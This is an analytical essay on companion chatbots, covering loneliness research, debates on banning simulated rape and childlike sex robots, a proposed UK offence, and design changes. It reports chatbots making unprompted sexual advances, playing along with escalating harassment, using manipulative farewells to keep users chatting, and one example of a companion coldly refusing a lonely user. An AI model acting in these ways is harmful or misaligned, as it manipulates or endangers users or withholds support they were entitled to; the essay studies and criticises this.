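A researcher who questions Ana before and after each chat will find that the companion relieves her loneliness on all 30 evenings. A researcher who questions her only on the first and last afternoons will also be right to find no change and no difference from Carla. Ben's companion relieves his loneliness every evening too, but he ends the month lonelier than he began, and he would probably still rate the companion very highly.

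The relief may also be too brief to show up in an ordinary questionnaire. If Ana's 7 points fade steadily over three hours, her loneliness across a 16-hour waking day falls by an average of about two thirds of a point. That is roughly a fortieth of a standard deviation in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, far too little for any of these trials to detect. Still, if nine o'clock is the worst hour of Ana's day, relief at that time matters more than the small change in her daily average suggests.

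Researchers could check whether real users are more like Ana or Ben by asking them several times a day how lonely they feel and who they have seen, starting before they get the app. Li collected daily reports of mood and connection, but only from students who were new to the chatbot and used it for two weeks.

### Objections to relief that works

Some critics would object to companions even if the relief were real, partly because comfort leaves the causes of loneliness in place. Loneliness pushes individuals to seek company, and someone who can relieve it by picking up a phone may never join a choir, for example.

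This is plausible, but the evidence from the trials is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' participants saw more people when they lost their chatbots. But Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, at least for the first two weeks, so the app hadn't reduced their desire for it. Hardly any of the students who texted Sam continued after the trial. The danger seems greatest for people who find a companion satisfying enough to keep, and short trials with volunteers who never asked for one will miss most of them.

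The objection also applies to society. People may be lonely because they work nights, the last bus leaves at six, or the day centre has closed. Selling them an artificial companion changes none of this, and it might make the problem easier for everyone else to ignore. Realbotix's current pitch to nursing homes makes this worry more concrete.

Companion chatbots may not remove the causes of loneliness, but that is no reason to reject them, just as we don't close food banks because they leave the causes of poverty in place. The objection applies much more strongly to a council that buys chatbots for its pensioners and then cuts their visits than to a pensioner who downloads one.

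The other objection is that the comfort rests on pretence. Robert Sparrow made this case in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), long before his work on sex robots. He argued that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is. He also held that everyone has a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to design products that encourage the delusion. If he was right, the argument should apply even more strongly to a machine that says "I love you".

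The first premise looks doubtful for chatbots. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were talking to a machine felt less lonely afterwards, by nearly as much as those who thought it was a person. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes research in which long-term users of a social chatbot knew what it was and still valued it. Feeling comforted by a chatbot may be no more deluded than crying at a film while knowing the characters aren't real.

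The argument is stronger when applied to the companies. Replika has advertised that it wants users to feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". That is presumably false, and lonely people have more reason than most to want to believe it. A company could offer the same conversation without making this claim.

Another version of the objection doesn't accuse users of any mistake. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by someone else, "because, in the end, there's nothing there". De Freitas and colleagues found that people did feel heard, so the two accounts conflict unless feeling heard differs from feeling known, as it may well do. A good listener can make a stranger feel heard in ten minutes, but being known takes someone who remembers and who cares how things turn out.

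This matters because loneliness is a gap between the connection people have and the connection they want. A companion might narrow the gap by providing some connection or by getting the user to settle for less. If a woman wants somebody to miss her when she's away, a program that writes "I missed you" may remove her feeling of loneliness without giving her what she wanted. She knows the program doesn't miss her, and she may reasonably decide that feeling better is good enough. But she is worse off than someone who is actually missed, and no loneliness scale would measure that difference.

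### People with no realistic alternative

The usual reply to both objections is that a real friend is better, but some people can't get one. Grohol lists people with social anxiety, a physical disability or a history of traumatic relationships, and people who live in remote places. Levy's second assumption is that such people would otherwise stay alone, and Jecker's case also depends on it. If that is true of someone, the fair comparison is between talking to a companion and talking to no one, which had poor results in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

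The evidence is thinnest for these people. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with a combined 95 people in each arm. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, which would be large, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so it is unclear whether the agents reduce loneliness or increase it.

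Two studies in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* are more encouraging. Among 291 older people living alone, those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In the other study, 50 older people with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell in the group with the fuller routine. The first study did not assign anyone to use the speaker, and everyone in the second had an assistant, so neither can separate the effect of having a device from other causes. None of this research tested a romantic companion. Jecker's claim about dignity doesn't depend on such data, but a nursing home that buys companions to reduce loneliness needs it, so Cox-George and Bewley's advice to wait for tests still holds for that purpose.

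It is also easy to assume too soon that someone has no alternative to a companion chatbot. The successful treatment in Li's study was messaging another student through an app. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. Neither approach requires curing a disability or building a new transport system, but both need somebody willing to organise them, and the calls need someone awake at the right time. The case for a companion is strongest at the hours that no volunteer will cover.

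Social anxiety is a harder case, because the anxious person often has alternatives and avoids them. Grohol distinguishes using a companion as a bridge back to people from using it as a retreat. A shy man might rehearse asking someone to dinner and then do it, or he might find the rehearsal so much more pleasant that he never does. For weeks, both uses could involve the same long conversations and the same relief afterwards. Researchers could tell them apart by counting the people he had seen, but not by measuring his loneliness.

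The harm from replacing human company with a chatbot also depends on how isolated the user is. A housebound woman with one visitor a week has far less human company to replace than a student does, but she would lose far more by telling that visitor not to come.

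## The case for and against banning simulated rape and childlike characters

Danaher generally advised treating sex robots as a social experiment, and he opposed a broad campaign against them. He was much less permissive about robots made for acting out rape and robots shaped like children. He considered using the criminal law against these, for reasons that didn't depend on showing that the robots lead anyone to commit a crime.

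### Danaher's argument from character

In 2014 Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, offered what he called a tentative argument for criminalisation. He deliberately took the hardest case for a ban, in which the robot can't be wronged and using it makes the user neither more nor less likely to hurt a person. The argument runs:

1. The criminal law may properly regulate morally wrong conduct, even if that conduct harms nobody else.
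2. Sex with a robot that signals refusal, or with a childlike robot, is wrong conduct of this kind.
3. So the criminal law may properly regulate it.

The first premise is a form of legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality can be a reason to restrict it. Danaher borrows two versions of this view without fully defending either. Steven Wall argues that the law may protect people's character because it may protect their well-being, and nobody lives well without a sound character. Antony Duff argues that the law may condemn public wrongs, meaning wrongs a community should hold people to account for, and he includes some hate speech among them. Anyone who thinks the criminal law should only prevent harm or serious offence to others will reject the first premise.

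Danaher uses video games to support the second premise. Most players see nothing wrong with killing characters in a game but would object to a game about abusing children, and the philosopher Morgan Luck argued that nobody has a good reason for treating the two differently. Stephanie Patridge replied that some images, unlike most images of killing in games, have a meaning that no reasonable person can ignore, because of how real people have suffered. Someone who enjoys a game in which the aim is rape either desires real rape or is insensitive to what the image means in a society where women live with the threat of it.

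Danaher thinks this applies even more strongly to robots, because the user acts with his own body rather than through a character on a screen. He cites an experiment in which people found it hard to perform mock violence, such as hitting someone's knee with a fake hammer, even though they knew it would do no damage. A man who enjoys acting out rape with a robot must either lack this resistance or have overcome it.

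The argument is weakest where it moves from what enjoyment shows about someone to what the law may do about it. Wall's principle would let the law protect character from damage, but banning the robot doesn't protect a man's character if his enjoyment only reveals a defect he already had. A ban could protect his character if using the robot made it worse, but that is a claim about effects, which the argument was meant to avoid. Duff's version avoids this problem, though it requires people to agree that a private act with a machine is a public concern.

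### Danaher's doubts

Danaher had many doubts about his own argument. In a blog post about the paper, *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), he wrote that he balked at how illiberal the argument seemed. In the paper he says he is very sympathetic to theories that limit the criminal law to preventing harm, and he worries about extending the law too far. He also accepts that good evidence that the robots reduced real sexual crimes would outweigh his argument.

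He also worried about enforcement, because catching users would mean monitoring what people do at home. He suggested that internet-connected robots would make this practical and that people may care less about privacy than they used to, but this does little to ease the worry. His better suggestion was to target manufacturers and sellers. He thought prison would be heavy-handed and probably disproportionate, and preferred fines, therapy or education.

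However, he didn't see missing evidence as a reason to wait. He expected research on the robots' effects to be as inconclusive as research on pornography, and argued that this might slightly strengthen the case for banning rape robots, because society already has a poor record of taking women's refusals seriously and shouldn't risk making it worse. He later drew on the same uncertainty to recommend experimenting with sex robots in general, so his different conclusion here must come from how bad he thinks these particular robots are.

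He took up this tension in *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2019), where he said he was "to some extent, arguing against" himself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested in 2014 that childlike robots might help to treat people attracted to children, much as methadone helps people addicted to heroin. Danaher agreed that a reasonable prospect of successfully testing this idea would justify a more open policy. But he concluded that there probably wasn't one, given how hard the research would be and what psychologists know about desire, and he recommended extreme caution.

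### Laws on childlike dolls

Governments have acted against childlike sex dolls without waiting for robots. In 2017 British prosecutors brought cases against several people who had bought the dolls online and imported them, using an 1876 customs law against importing indecent or obscene objects. Danaher reports that they acted because they saw a link between buying the dolls and other sexual offences against children. In June 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to ban the import, distribution and sale of childlike dolls and robots. Its stated grounds were that the dolls lead to rape, make rape easier and normalise sex between adults and minors. Unlike Danaher's argument, these grounds are claims about the dolls' effects.

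An import ban does not cover a doll that someone makes at home. Chatterjee, in *Child sex dolls and robots*, found that English law on the dolls was patchy, with no single statute that fitted them well. She proposed new sexual offences justified by harm, but found it difficult to justify the same restrictions for dolls that are pure fantasy creations. She would exempt such dolls when people make them themselves for purely private use.

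An Australian government research agency looked for evidence about the effects of childlike sex dolls and found none in either direction. Its 2019 report still called it reasonable to assume that the dolls could make abuse more likely. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, objected that the agency had taken one side while admitting it had no data.

The first survey of people who own childlike dolls covered 205 men recruited through online forums, 85 of whom owned one. The other 120 were attracted to children but had no doll, and 79% of them said they would be interested in having one.

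The results give some support to each side. Owners were less preoccupied with sex and reported less arousal at hypothetical scenarios of abuse, which is consistent with the dolls providing an outlet. But they also reported more objectifying behaviour and expected more enjoyment from sexual contact with a child, which is consistent with the dolls strengthening the desire.

As with the research on adult dolls, a single survey can't show whether owning a doll changed anyone. This one also measured feelings and inclinations, but not whether anyone had abused a child. The men decided for themselves whether a doll counted as childlike. Owners also had a reason to make dolls look harmless, since several legislatures were restricting the dolls. A government that bans them is therefore acting on a moral judgement or as a precaution, and it would be more honest to say so than to claim a proven link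 to abuse.

### The "Invisible No More" report

The most detailed case for restricting similar material in chatbots comes from a group of mostly legal scholars. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, spent five months examining how chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls. They reviewed research, company policies and the law of England and Wales, and interviewed 15 people from support organisations, technology and law. They divide the problem into four types:

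- Chatbot-driven abuse: the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, for example by making unwanted sexual advances.
- Chatbot-enabled abuse: the chatbot helps a user to abuse someone, for example with advice on stalking.
- Chatbot-simulated abuse: the user starts a role-play of abuse and the chatbot acts it out with them.
- Chatbot-normalising abuse: the chatbot makes abuse seem acceptable, for example by agreeing with an insult about women or letting it pass.

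The types can overlap. An unprompted message from a companion suggesting sexual role-play could be both driven and simulated abuse. The scheme is still useful because it separates cases that call for different responses. Stalking and unwanted advances to a user have victims, whatever anyone thinks about fiction.

Simulated abuse is the disputed type. McGlynn and colleagues avoid calling it role-play because they think "play" makes it sound harmless. Following a European treaty, they define violence against women as acts that cause harm to women or are likely to. Under that definition, a simulated scene counts as violence only if it probably leads to harm, and critics and defenders disagree about whether it does.

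McGlynn and colleagues began their review with 2,345 studies but found only 12 academic studies and four reports by other organisations on the subject. Six of the 12 were about Replika, and only five were peer reviewed. Nine of the studies used data from 2023 or earlier. Just one explicitly described its findings as violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers saw the behaviour but didn't recognise it as this kind of harm.

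The contrast between 2,345 and 12 is less dramatic than it sounds, because the search combined broad terms such as "chatgpt" and "harm" and was bound to return many irrelevant papers. The reviewers also excluded studies of men who abuse chatbots, the behaviour that most worried critics of sex robots. Still, 12 studies is very few for products with so many users, and the point about old data is a good one.

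Nobody knows how common simulated abuse is. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play accounted for over 12%, but that figure includes every kind. They think scenes without consent are probably common but say this needs more research.

McGlynn and colleagues found that existing English law might already cover some of this material. A law against publishing obscene matter could apply to someone who shares an abusive character with other users. Another law, on obscene messages sent over a public network, doesn't require anyone to receive the message, so it could cover what a user types to a chatbot in private. They think prosecutions are unlikely and want the government to review the law.

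### The proposed offence of dangerous deployment

Their main proposal is a new crime aimed at whoever creates or supplies a chatbot. Under the draft, deploying a chatbot would be dangerous if there was a substantial risk of its generating any of the following:

- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user
- certain sexual images, most of which are already illegal
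- content that simulates sex without consent, or sex with a child under 13
- content that helps or encourages a user to commit one of a list of serious offences

A provider could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as testing, checking users' ages, releasing the product in phases and fixing problems after launch. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison, and people affected by the content could sue.

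The case for a special offence is that companies are hard to convict under the present law. For most crimes, prosecutors have to find one very senior person who had the guilty knowledge or intention. That is difficult when dozens of employees each made a small decision and the chatbot can't intend anything. The new offence wouldn't require guilty knowledge or intention. McGlynn and colleagues compare it with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, where the law punishes people for exposing others to danger, and with recent laws that punish companies for failing to prevent bribery or fraud.

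The comparison with dangerous driving works well for a chatbot that coaches a stalker, but less well for simulated sex without consent between adult characters. We know how dangerous driving kills people, but nobody has shown that these scenes hurt anyone outside them. Without that evidence, this part of the offence needs something like Danaher's moral argument, which he had doubts about himself.

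The draft is also unclear about what a defendant must prove, and its exceptions are narrow. According to the report's explanation, a company need only produce enough evidence of its precautions, after which the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. But the draft wording requires the company to "prove" it. The other exceptions cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom, but not literature, education or therapy. A general assistant that helps a novelist write a rape scene would seem to fall within the offence, and its maker's defence would depend on a court finding its precautions reasonable.

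McGlynn and colleagues also want Britain to bring all chatbots under its Online Safety Act, pass a new AI safety law with compulsory risk assessments, and set up a commission to hear complaints. Someone who thinks adult role-play is harmless could support most of these measures, but not the ban on simulation.

### How far text role-play resembles fiction

Danaher's argument applies only partly to companion chatbots. He says that acting through a character gives a player some distance from the act, so it is harder to draw conclusions about the player than about someone using a robot. A companion chatbot's user also acts through a character, and typing is even further removed from the physical acts in the fake-hammer experiment.

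But Danaher also holds that a player, unlike a reader, helps create the scene each time and so bears some responsibility for it. The same is true of companion chatbot users, who write part of the scene themselves.

Danaher also assumes that the user is a man playing the attacker. He briefly mentions women's fantasies of being overpowered but sets them aside because he sees nothing in them for the criminal law to consider. With a companion chatbot, the user can play either part or narrate, and many users are women. A rule against simulating nonconsensual sex would therefore cover scenes that his argument was not meant to cover.

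Written fiction about terrible acts is mostly legal, although English law doesn't exempt text altogether. One obscenity case concerned a written online conversation between two people about abusing children. The Online Safety Act's age-check rules for pornography, however, don't apply to sites that offer only text. Danaher thought a US Supreme Court decision that protected computer-generated sexual images of children as free speech might have a similar legal effect for robots in America, but he doubted that it settled the moral question.

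The comparison with fiction fails because the user directs the story. A novelist decides how a rape scene begins, when it ends and what it does to the victim afterwards. A companion chatbot writes whatever fits the user's last message, and one trained to please him will tend to continue in the direction he chooses, so the story need never show the aftermath. McGlynn and colleagues complain that chatbots treat refusal and distress in a role-play as part of the narrative. A character's refusal is part of the narrative, as it would be in a novel, but treating the user's own refusal that way is a serious failure.

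### Adult themes

If acting out rape made some users more likely to commit it, that would be the strongest reason for a ban. McGlynn and colleagues say the scenes may desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse, and that a personalised story may blur the line between fantasy and everyday life more than pornography does. This is plausible, but none of the studies they discuss followed users to test it. The outlet hypothesis, that acting out rape makes users less likely to commit it, is no better supported. The point in *Robots rape and representation* about what such acts represent doesn't settle the matter either, since many legal novels also represent rape.

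The harm to free expression is more certain. McGlynn and colleagues answer this objection by citing a case in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a conviction for publishing obscene material online, partly because anybody could see the material on a free preview page. That reasoning supports restricting what a platform puts on its public pages, or characters that users share with everyone, but it gives much less support to restricting a private conversation between an adult and a program.

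Some survivors of abuse may also want to use these scenes to replay what happened to them with a different ending, in which they get away or somebody believes them. This could help some survivors and distress others, and trying it with a companion chatbot is risky, particularly if the chatbot continues the scene when the user wants to stop. But a filter that blocks every scene of sexual violence would block these too. Other survivors may find it appalling that companies sell such role-play at all. McGlynn and colleagues relied on support services and public testimony because they couldn't interview survivors safely in the time they had, but anyone drafting a ban should consult survivors first.

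On balance, current evidence doesn't justify a complete ban on the theme for adults. The case is much stronger for narrower rules that require companies not to start such scenes unprompted, not to offer them to minors, and to stop when the user steps out of the story. Scenes about a real, identifiable woman raise a separate problem because she never agreed to appear in them. McGlynn and colleagues think using her likeness in this way could already break data protection law.

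### Sexual content about children

The case for a ban is far stronger when the character is a child. Two adults can safely agree to act out a fantasy of force, so an interest in the fantasy need not be an interest in rape. Sex with a child has no safe, consensual version. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for enjoying the scene as a participant, which makes Danaher's inference about the user's moral character much more reliable here, even when the scene is only text.

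A ban would also have very few drawbacks. People can write novels and memoirs about child abuse, and teach about it, without a chatbot playing a child in a sexual scene for the user's pleasure. A survivor can describe what happened to her, and a companion can respond with sympathy, without turning the conversation into role-play. Treatment is the only serious benefit anyone has proposed. If Arkin's idea ever deserved testing, that should happen in a supervised trial. A commercial app that rewards long conversations would be one of the worst places for it.

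So companies should not provide sexual role-play involving child characters, and the law can reasonably ban it without waiting for proof of its effects. The draft offence is too narrow. It covers simulated sex with a child under 13, so a scene with a 14-year-old character portrayed as willing might fall outside that clause. The report's argument gives no reason for this age limit.

Punishing users for private text is harder to defend. Chatterjee's exemption for self-made dolls suggests leaving alone what a person writes entirely for himself, but a commercial chatbot service partly writes the conversation, so it is unclear whether the exemption would apply. Finding offenders would mean searching intimate conversations, and software that looked for sexual references to children would also flag abuse survivors talking about their own past. Fear of being reported to the police might also discourage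 people who are worried about their attractions from asking for help. An offence aimed at users could also catch a 15-year-old who typed a sexual scene about characters of the same age, even though the law ought to protect that teenager from the product.

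## Design changes and the evidence for each

Bans deal with the worst content, but most complaints about companion chatbots concern products that will stay legal. Danaher advised people who disliked the sex robots on sale to build better ones. Critics of companion chatbots have likewise suggested at least nine design changes. Researchers have tested some of these changes, though often on people who had no relationship with the chatbot.

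### Feminist pornography as a model

In the 1980s Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin campaigned for a law that would let women sue over the harm pornography did to them as a group. Other feminists replied that many women enjoy pornography, and some enjoy making it, so the solution to bad pornography was to make it better. In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher identifies three schools of thought on how to do this, and he thinks robot makers could learn from all of them.

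The content school changes what the films show. The director Candida Royalle, for example, cast women of all ages and concentrated on tenderness. A chatbot company would do the equivalent by changing the characters it supplies itself. Danaher notes a risk of replacing one stereotype with another, because some women enjoy fantasies of being dominated. The same problem arises on Character.AI. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.8 million character descriptions from the site, analysed 2,468 of them and drew on 2,078 Reddit posts. It found that users wanted intimate role-play with young, masculine characters who held power over them. A company that replaced all its domineering characters with considerate ones would be going against what many of its customers want.

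The procedural school focuses more on how people make the film. Tristan Taormino talks to her performers at length about what they like and lets them help decide what to shoot and with whom. A companion has no performers for this approach to protect, but the question of who gets a say still applies. A company could include women and companion users among the people who write the personas and decide what the model may do.

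The contextual school holds that even very objectifying pornography can be feminist if it is sold and watched in a setting where people take women's views seriously. This approach is the hardest of the three to apply to a companion chatbot, because the conversation happens in private, often without anyone else knowing. The company controls the shop page, the sign-up screens and perhaps a user forum, but little else about the setting.

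Danaher concedes that customers may prefer the stereotyped models, since feminist pornography has remained niche. He was more hopeful about robots because the debate was ahead of the technology, which gave women a chance to influence it early. That chance has mostly passed for companion chatbots. Reform now means altering products that people are already attached to, which went badly for Replika in 2023.

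### Removing sexual content

Removing sexual content would address several criticisms at once, including objections to ever-willing partners and to unwanted advances. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority took action against the company, Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, which subscribers had paid for, from its app worldwide. Roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

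That study treats the removal as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes things for everyone at once. Users hadn't chosen the change, so selection effects are less of a problem than in most research on companions. The study found that many users reacted as though a different companion had replaced the one they knew. Those who saw it this way were more likely to mourn the old companion, and they thought less of the new one. In late March the company partly gave in, letting only users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

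Complaints about unwanted advances fell sharply after the removal, so it seems to have helped users who had never wanted the flirting and hurt users who had come to depend on it. The evidence for both effects is weaker than a trial would provide, because every user lost the feature, which left no comparison group, and the company may have adjusted its filters several more times afterwards. The partial reversal did create two groups, divided by when users joined, but the earlier users had also had longer to become attached. Nobody checked whether users treated women differently once the role-play stopped, which is what Gutiu would have wanted to know.

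A study that randomly chose users to lose their companions would be hard to justify. Smith and colleagues point out that people may grieve for a companion when a study ends, even if they met it only because researchers paid for the subscription. Deliberately taking a companion from someone who has had it for years would be worse.

Later changes by other companies have upset users in similar ways. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes how a new safeguard or model can make the companion seem to break up with its user. These users blame the platform, believe the loss could be undone, and may get stuck trying to repair it. The most intense grief appeared in posts that described the companion in strongly human terms. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) missed the gifts, flowers and poems a chatbot used to send, and told it, "you don't do those things anymore." In *Large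 Language Lovers*, people with AI partners found technology companies' changes more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. Some responded by moving the companion to another platform, so a provider that removes sexual content may only send its most attached users elsewhere.

Providers differ on how much sexual content to allow adults. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for users who had verified their age, then abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly because of concerns about attachment. xAI released a companion in 2025 that pushed sexually explicit role-play. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the app was rated for ages 12 and over at launch. Character.AI said in late October 2025 that it would bar under-18s. Its users complain both that characters are too sexual and that they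 aren't sexual enough, so no single setting would satisfy everyone.

If a company decides to remove something, it could at least announce the date, explain the reason and let people save their conversations. Knox and colleagues suggest learning from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were distressed when a neglected one died, but a well-kept one could find a partner and leave. A companion might have a similar happy ending. The idea is appealing, but no one has tested it, and some users might feel they had been left for someone else.

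### Declining or ending abusive exchanges

Many critics want companion chatbots that can say no, and sex robot makers heard the same request. Danaher mentions that the developer of a robot called Samantha planned to let it refuse sex. Sparrow's warning still applies, since a companion that refuses and then gives in may be worse than one that never refuses. Designers also need to know how often companions refuse now and what users do after a refusal.

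Companion chatbots seem to rarely refuse users. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations that users had posted online. Chatbots played along about 60% to 70% of the time when a user's messages suddenly became more sexual or violent, and about 45% of the time when they suddenly became more harassing. The true rates may be lower, because the study selected at least some of these conversations for chatbot messages that had scored high for harmful content, which would favour cases where the chatbot played along.

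General assistants vary widely in how often they declare an abusive conversation over. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 conversations with each of eight models, run in July 2026. In each, a scripted user asked for help with something harmless, such as fixing code, and became more abusive over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of the 48, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10, and the other four models in none.

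However, not all of those four put up with the abuse. Claude Fable 5 stepped back from the task in 42 of its 48 conversations and objected to the user's tone in 47, but always said it was still available. Grok 4.5 mostly kept working. Gemini tended to leave with a line like "I will leave the conversation here" and never mentioned the user's behavior.

For a critic like Gutiu, this difference matters at least as much as who leaves. A user who hears an objection learns what was wrong, whereas a silent exit could look like a technical fault. Guey and colleagues also warn that these replies are only statements. A model can announce that it is leaving and still answer the next message, unless the company builds a way to close the chat. The tests involved no romance and no real users, so they can't show how any of these replies would affect a person.

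Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers only to rate how appropriate various systems' replies to abuse were. Polite refusal scored well with nearly everyone. Opinions of other replies depended on the rater's age and on how severe the abuse was.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a field study of people talking to an Alexa chatbot at home. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports on 13,276 conversations containing offensive remarks, collected between May and August 2020. The chatbot used one type of reply throughout each conversation, and the researchers counted how many people offended again.

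| Type of reply | Example | Offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Objection, then a new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say." | 47% |
| Refusal, then a new topic | "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Sympathy, then a new topic | "If I could talk about it I would" | 43% |
| Refusal using the person's name, then a new topic | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | 41% |

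A refusal alone had almost no effect on the rate of repeat offenses, while a refusal followed by a new topic halved it. This doesn't necessarily mean that users felt sorry. After a refusal alone, they can do little except repeat themselves or leave, but a question gives them something to answer. Among users who didn't offend again, the conversation lasted about one more turn after a plain refusal and about 13 after a refusal with a new topic.

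Li and colleagues worried about their own result. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default, so an assistant that smoothly changes the subject might teach people that abuse goes unchallenged. But objecting before changing the subject worked as well as politely avoiding it, which suggests that a designer can have the chatbot say what was wrong without losing the benefit.

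This is limited evidence about companions. It is unclear from the paper whether the chatbot picked the type of reply at random, and the chatbot could use names only with people who had given one. The users were also new to the chatbot, and a man who has had the same AI girlfriend for a year might respond quite differently. Nobody checked how the users spoke to people afterwards.

Refusal can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and have nobody to talk to, and the chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and recommends other resources. This would be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would feel cruel from a companion that has spent months encouraging the user to confide in it. A companion that can refuse therefore needs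 to distinguish abuse from distress, and it should probably object to what the user said without withdrawing from the user altogether.

### Less stereotyped personas and better-matched intimacy

The arguments about symbolism and objectification are both reasons to make personas less stereotyped, but no study has given users different defaults to see whether their attitudes change. Defaults also have a limited effect on a site where users write the characters. Kieserman and colleagues cite earlier work that found masculine characters on Character.AI were often cold and possessive and feminine ones caring. The company didn't write those characters, but it can decide which ones new users see first.

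*AI-induced sexual harassment* argues that companions should match the user's level of intimacy to prevent unwanted advances. If a user keeps things friendly, the companion should too. This would suit both groups of complainers on Character.AI better than a single setting for everyone. But a companion that simply mirrors its user will also escalate when the user does. *Illusions of Intimacy* found that chatbots already did this, matching users' levels of harassment and sexual content. It would be safer for the companion to become less intimate as soon as the user does, and more intimate only when the user has clearly asked for it.

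Matching a chatbot's companionship behaviour to what the user wants is probably feasible, at least in part. *CompanionSim* (2026) instructed chatbots to show one companionship behaviour in each of 2,100 simulated conversations. An automated judge found the intended behaviour in 84% of them, and no behaviour appeared in more than 14% of the conversations where it had not been requested. Instructions therefore mostly work, but a user who has said no to flirting would notice the failures. No published test shows whether matching reduces unwanted advances.

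### Letting users leave

The evidence for an easy exit is better. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left soonest after a neutral goodbye. A company could easily stop using the manipulative replies, and the only obvious downside would be some lost chatting time. But the experiment covered a single conversation, so it can't show whether a neutral goodbye protects anyone from dependence over a year.

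Ending a relationship with a companion chatbot is harder than ending a chat. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companion, and one who stopped talking to it for a day because he couldn't work out what would happen to it when he was gone. An "end conversation" button doesn't address that concern. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest controls that would let teenagers pause, reset or leave a companion, but these are still only proposals.

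### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Reminders that a chatbot is not human appeal to lawmakers because the theory behind them is simple. If people grow attached because they forget they are talking to a machine, telling them should weaken the attachment. Sparrow's objection to robot dogs, that the comfort they give depends on delusion, supports the same reasoning. New York and California already require companion chatbots to give regular reminders.

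Hardly anyone seems to need a label to know that a chatbot is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some saw a label saying it was an AI, some saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of those who had seen neither knew they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Nearly 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

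Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them was more useful. It made the chatbot less persuasive, although only 79% of the people who saw the notice could recall it later. The participants weren't lonely people talking to a partner, so the result may not apply to companion apps, but it suggests that companies are disclosing the wrong fact. Companion users know they're talking to a machine, but they may think less about the company behind it, which earns more if they stay. A companion app could disclose that incentive when it offers a subscription in the middle of an intimate conversation.

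The other half of the theory, that knowing a companion is a machine weakens attachment, also looks doubtful. In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper against relying on reminders, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They note that people in relationships with chatbots know what their companions are and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. On this account, a reminder might even strengthen the attachment.

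Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a companion chatbot isn't human could do harm. Someone whose only source of support is a chatbot may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't human. They fear that in extreme cases a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts by presenting the companion as something the user can't reach in this world. These arguments draw on related research rather than a trial, and there is very little evidence for the suicide risk in particular. They would keep reminders but want research on when to send or withhold them.

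A standard reminder such as "You are talking to an AI" does not address the belief that the machine has feelings. A person can know that her companion is an AI and still think it misses her. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which conversation shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, and people who had the warmer versions saw them more as a friend than as a tool.

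Reminders might work better if they appeared only when relevant. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, has a category for replies that resist when a user attributes human qualities to the chatbot. If a user asks whether the companion was sad while he was away, it could say that it doesn't wait or feel sad, then ask about his day. This would at least answer his question, whereas a banner every few hours interrupts whatever he is talking about.

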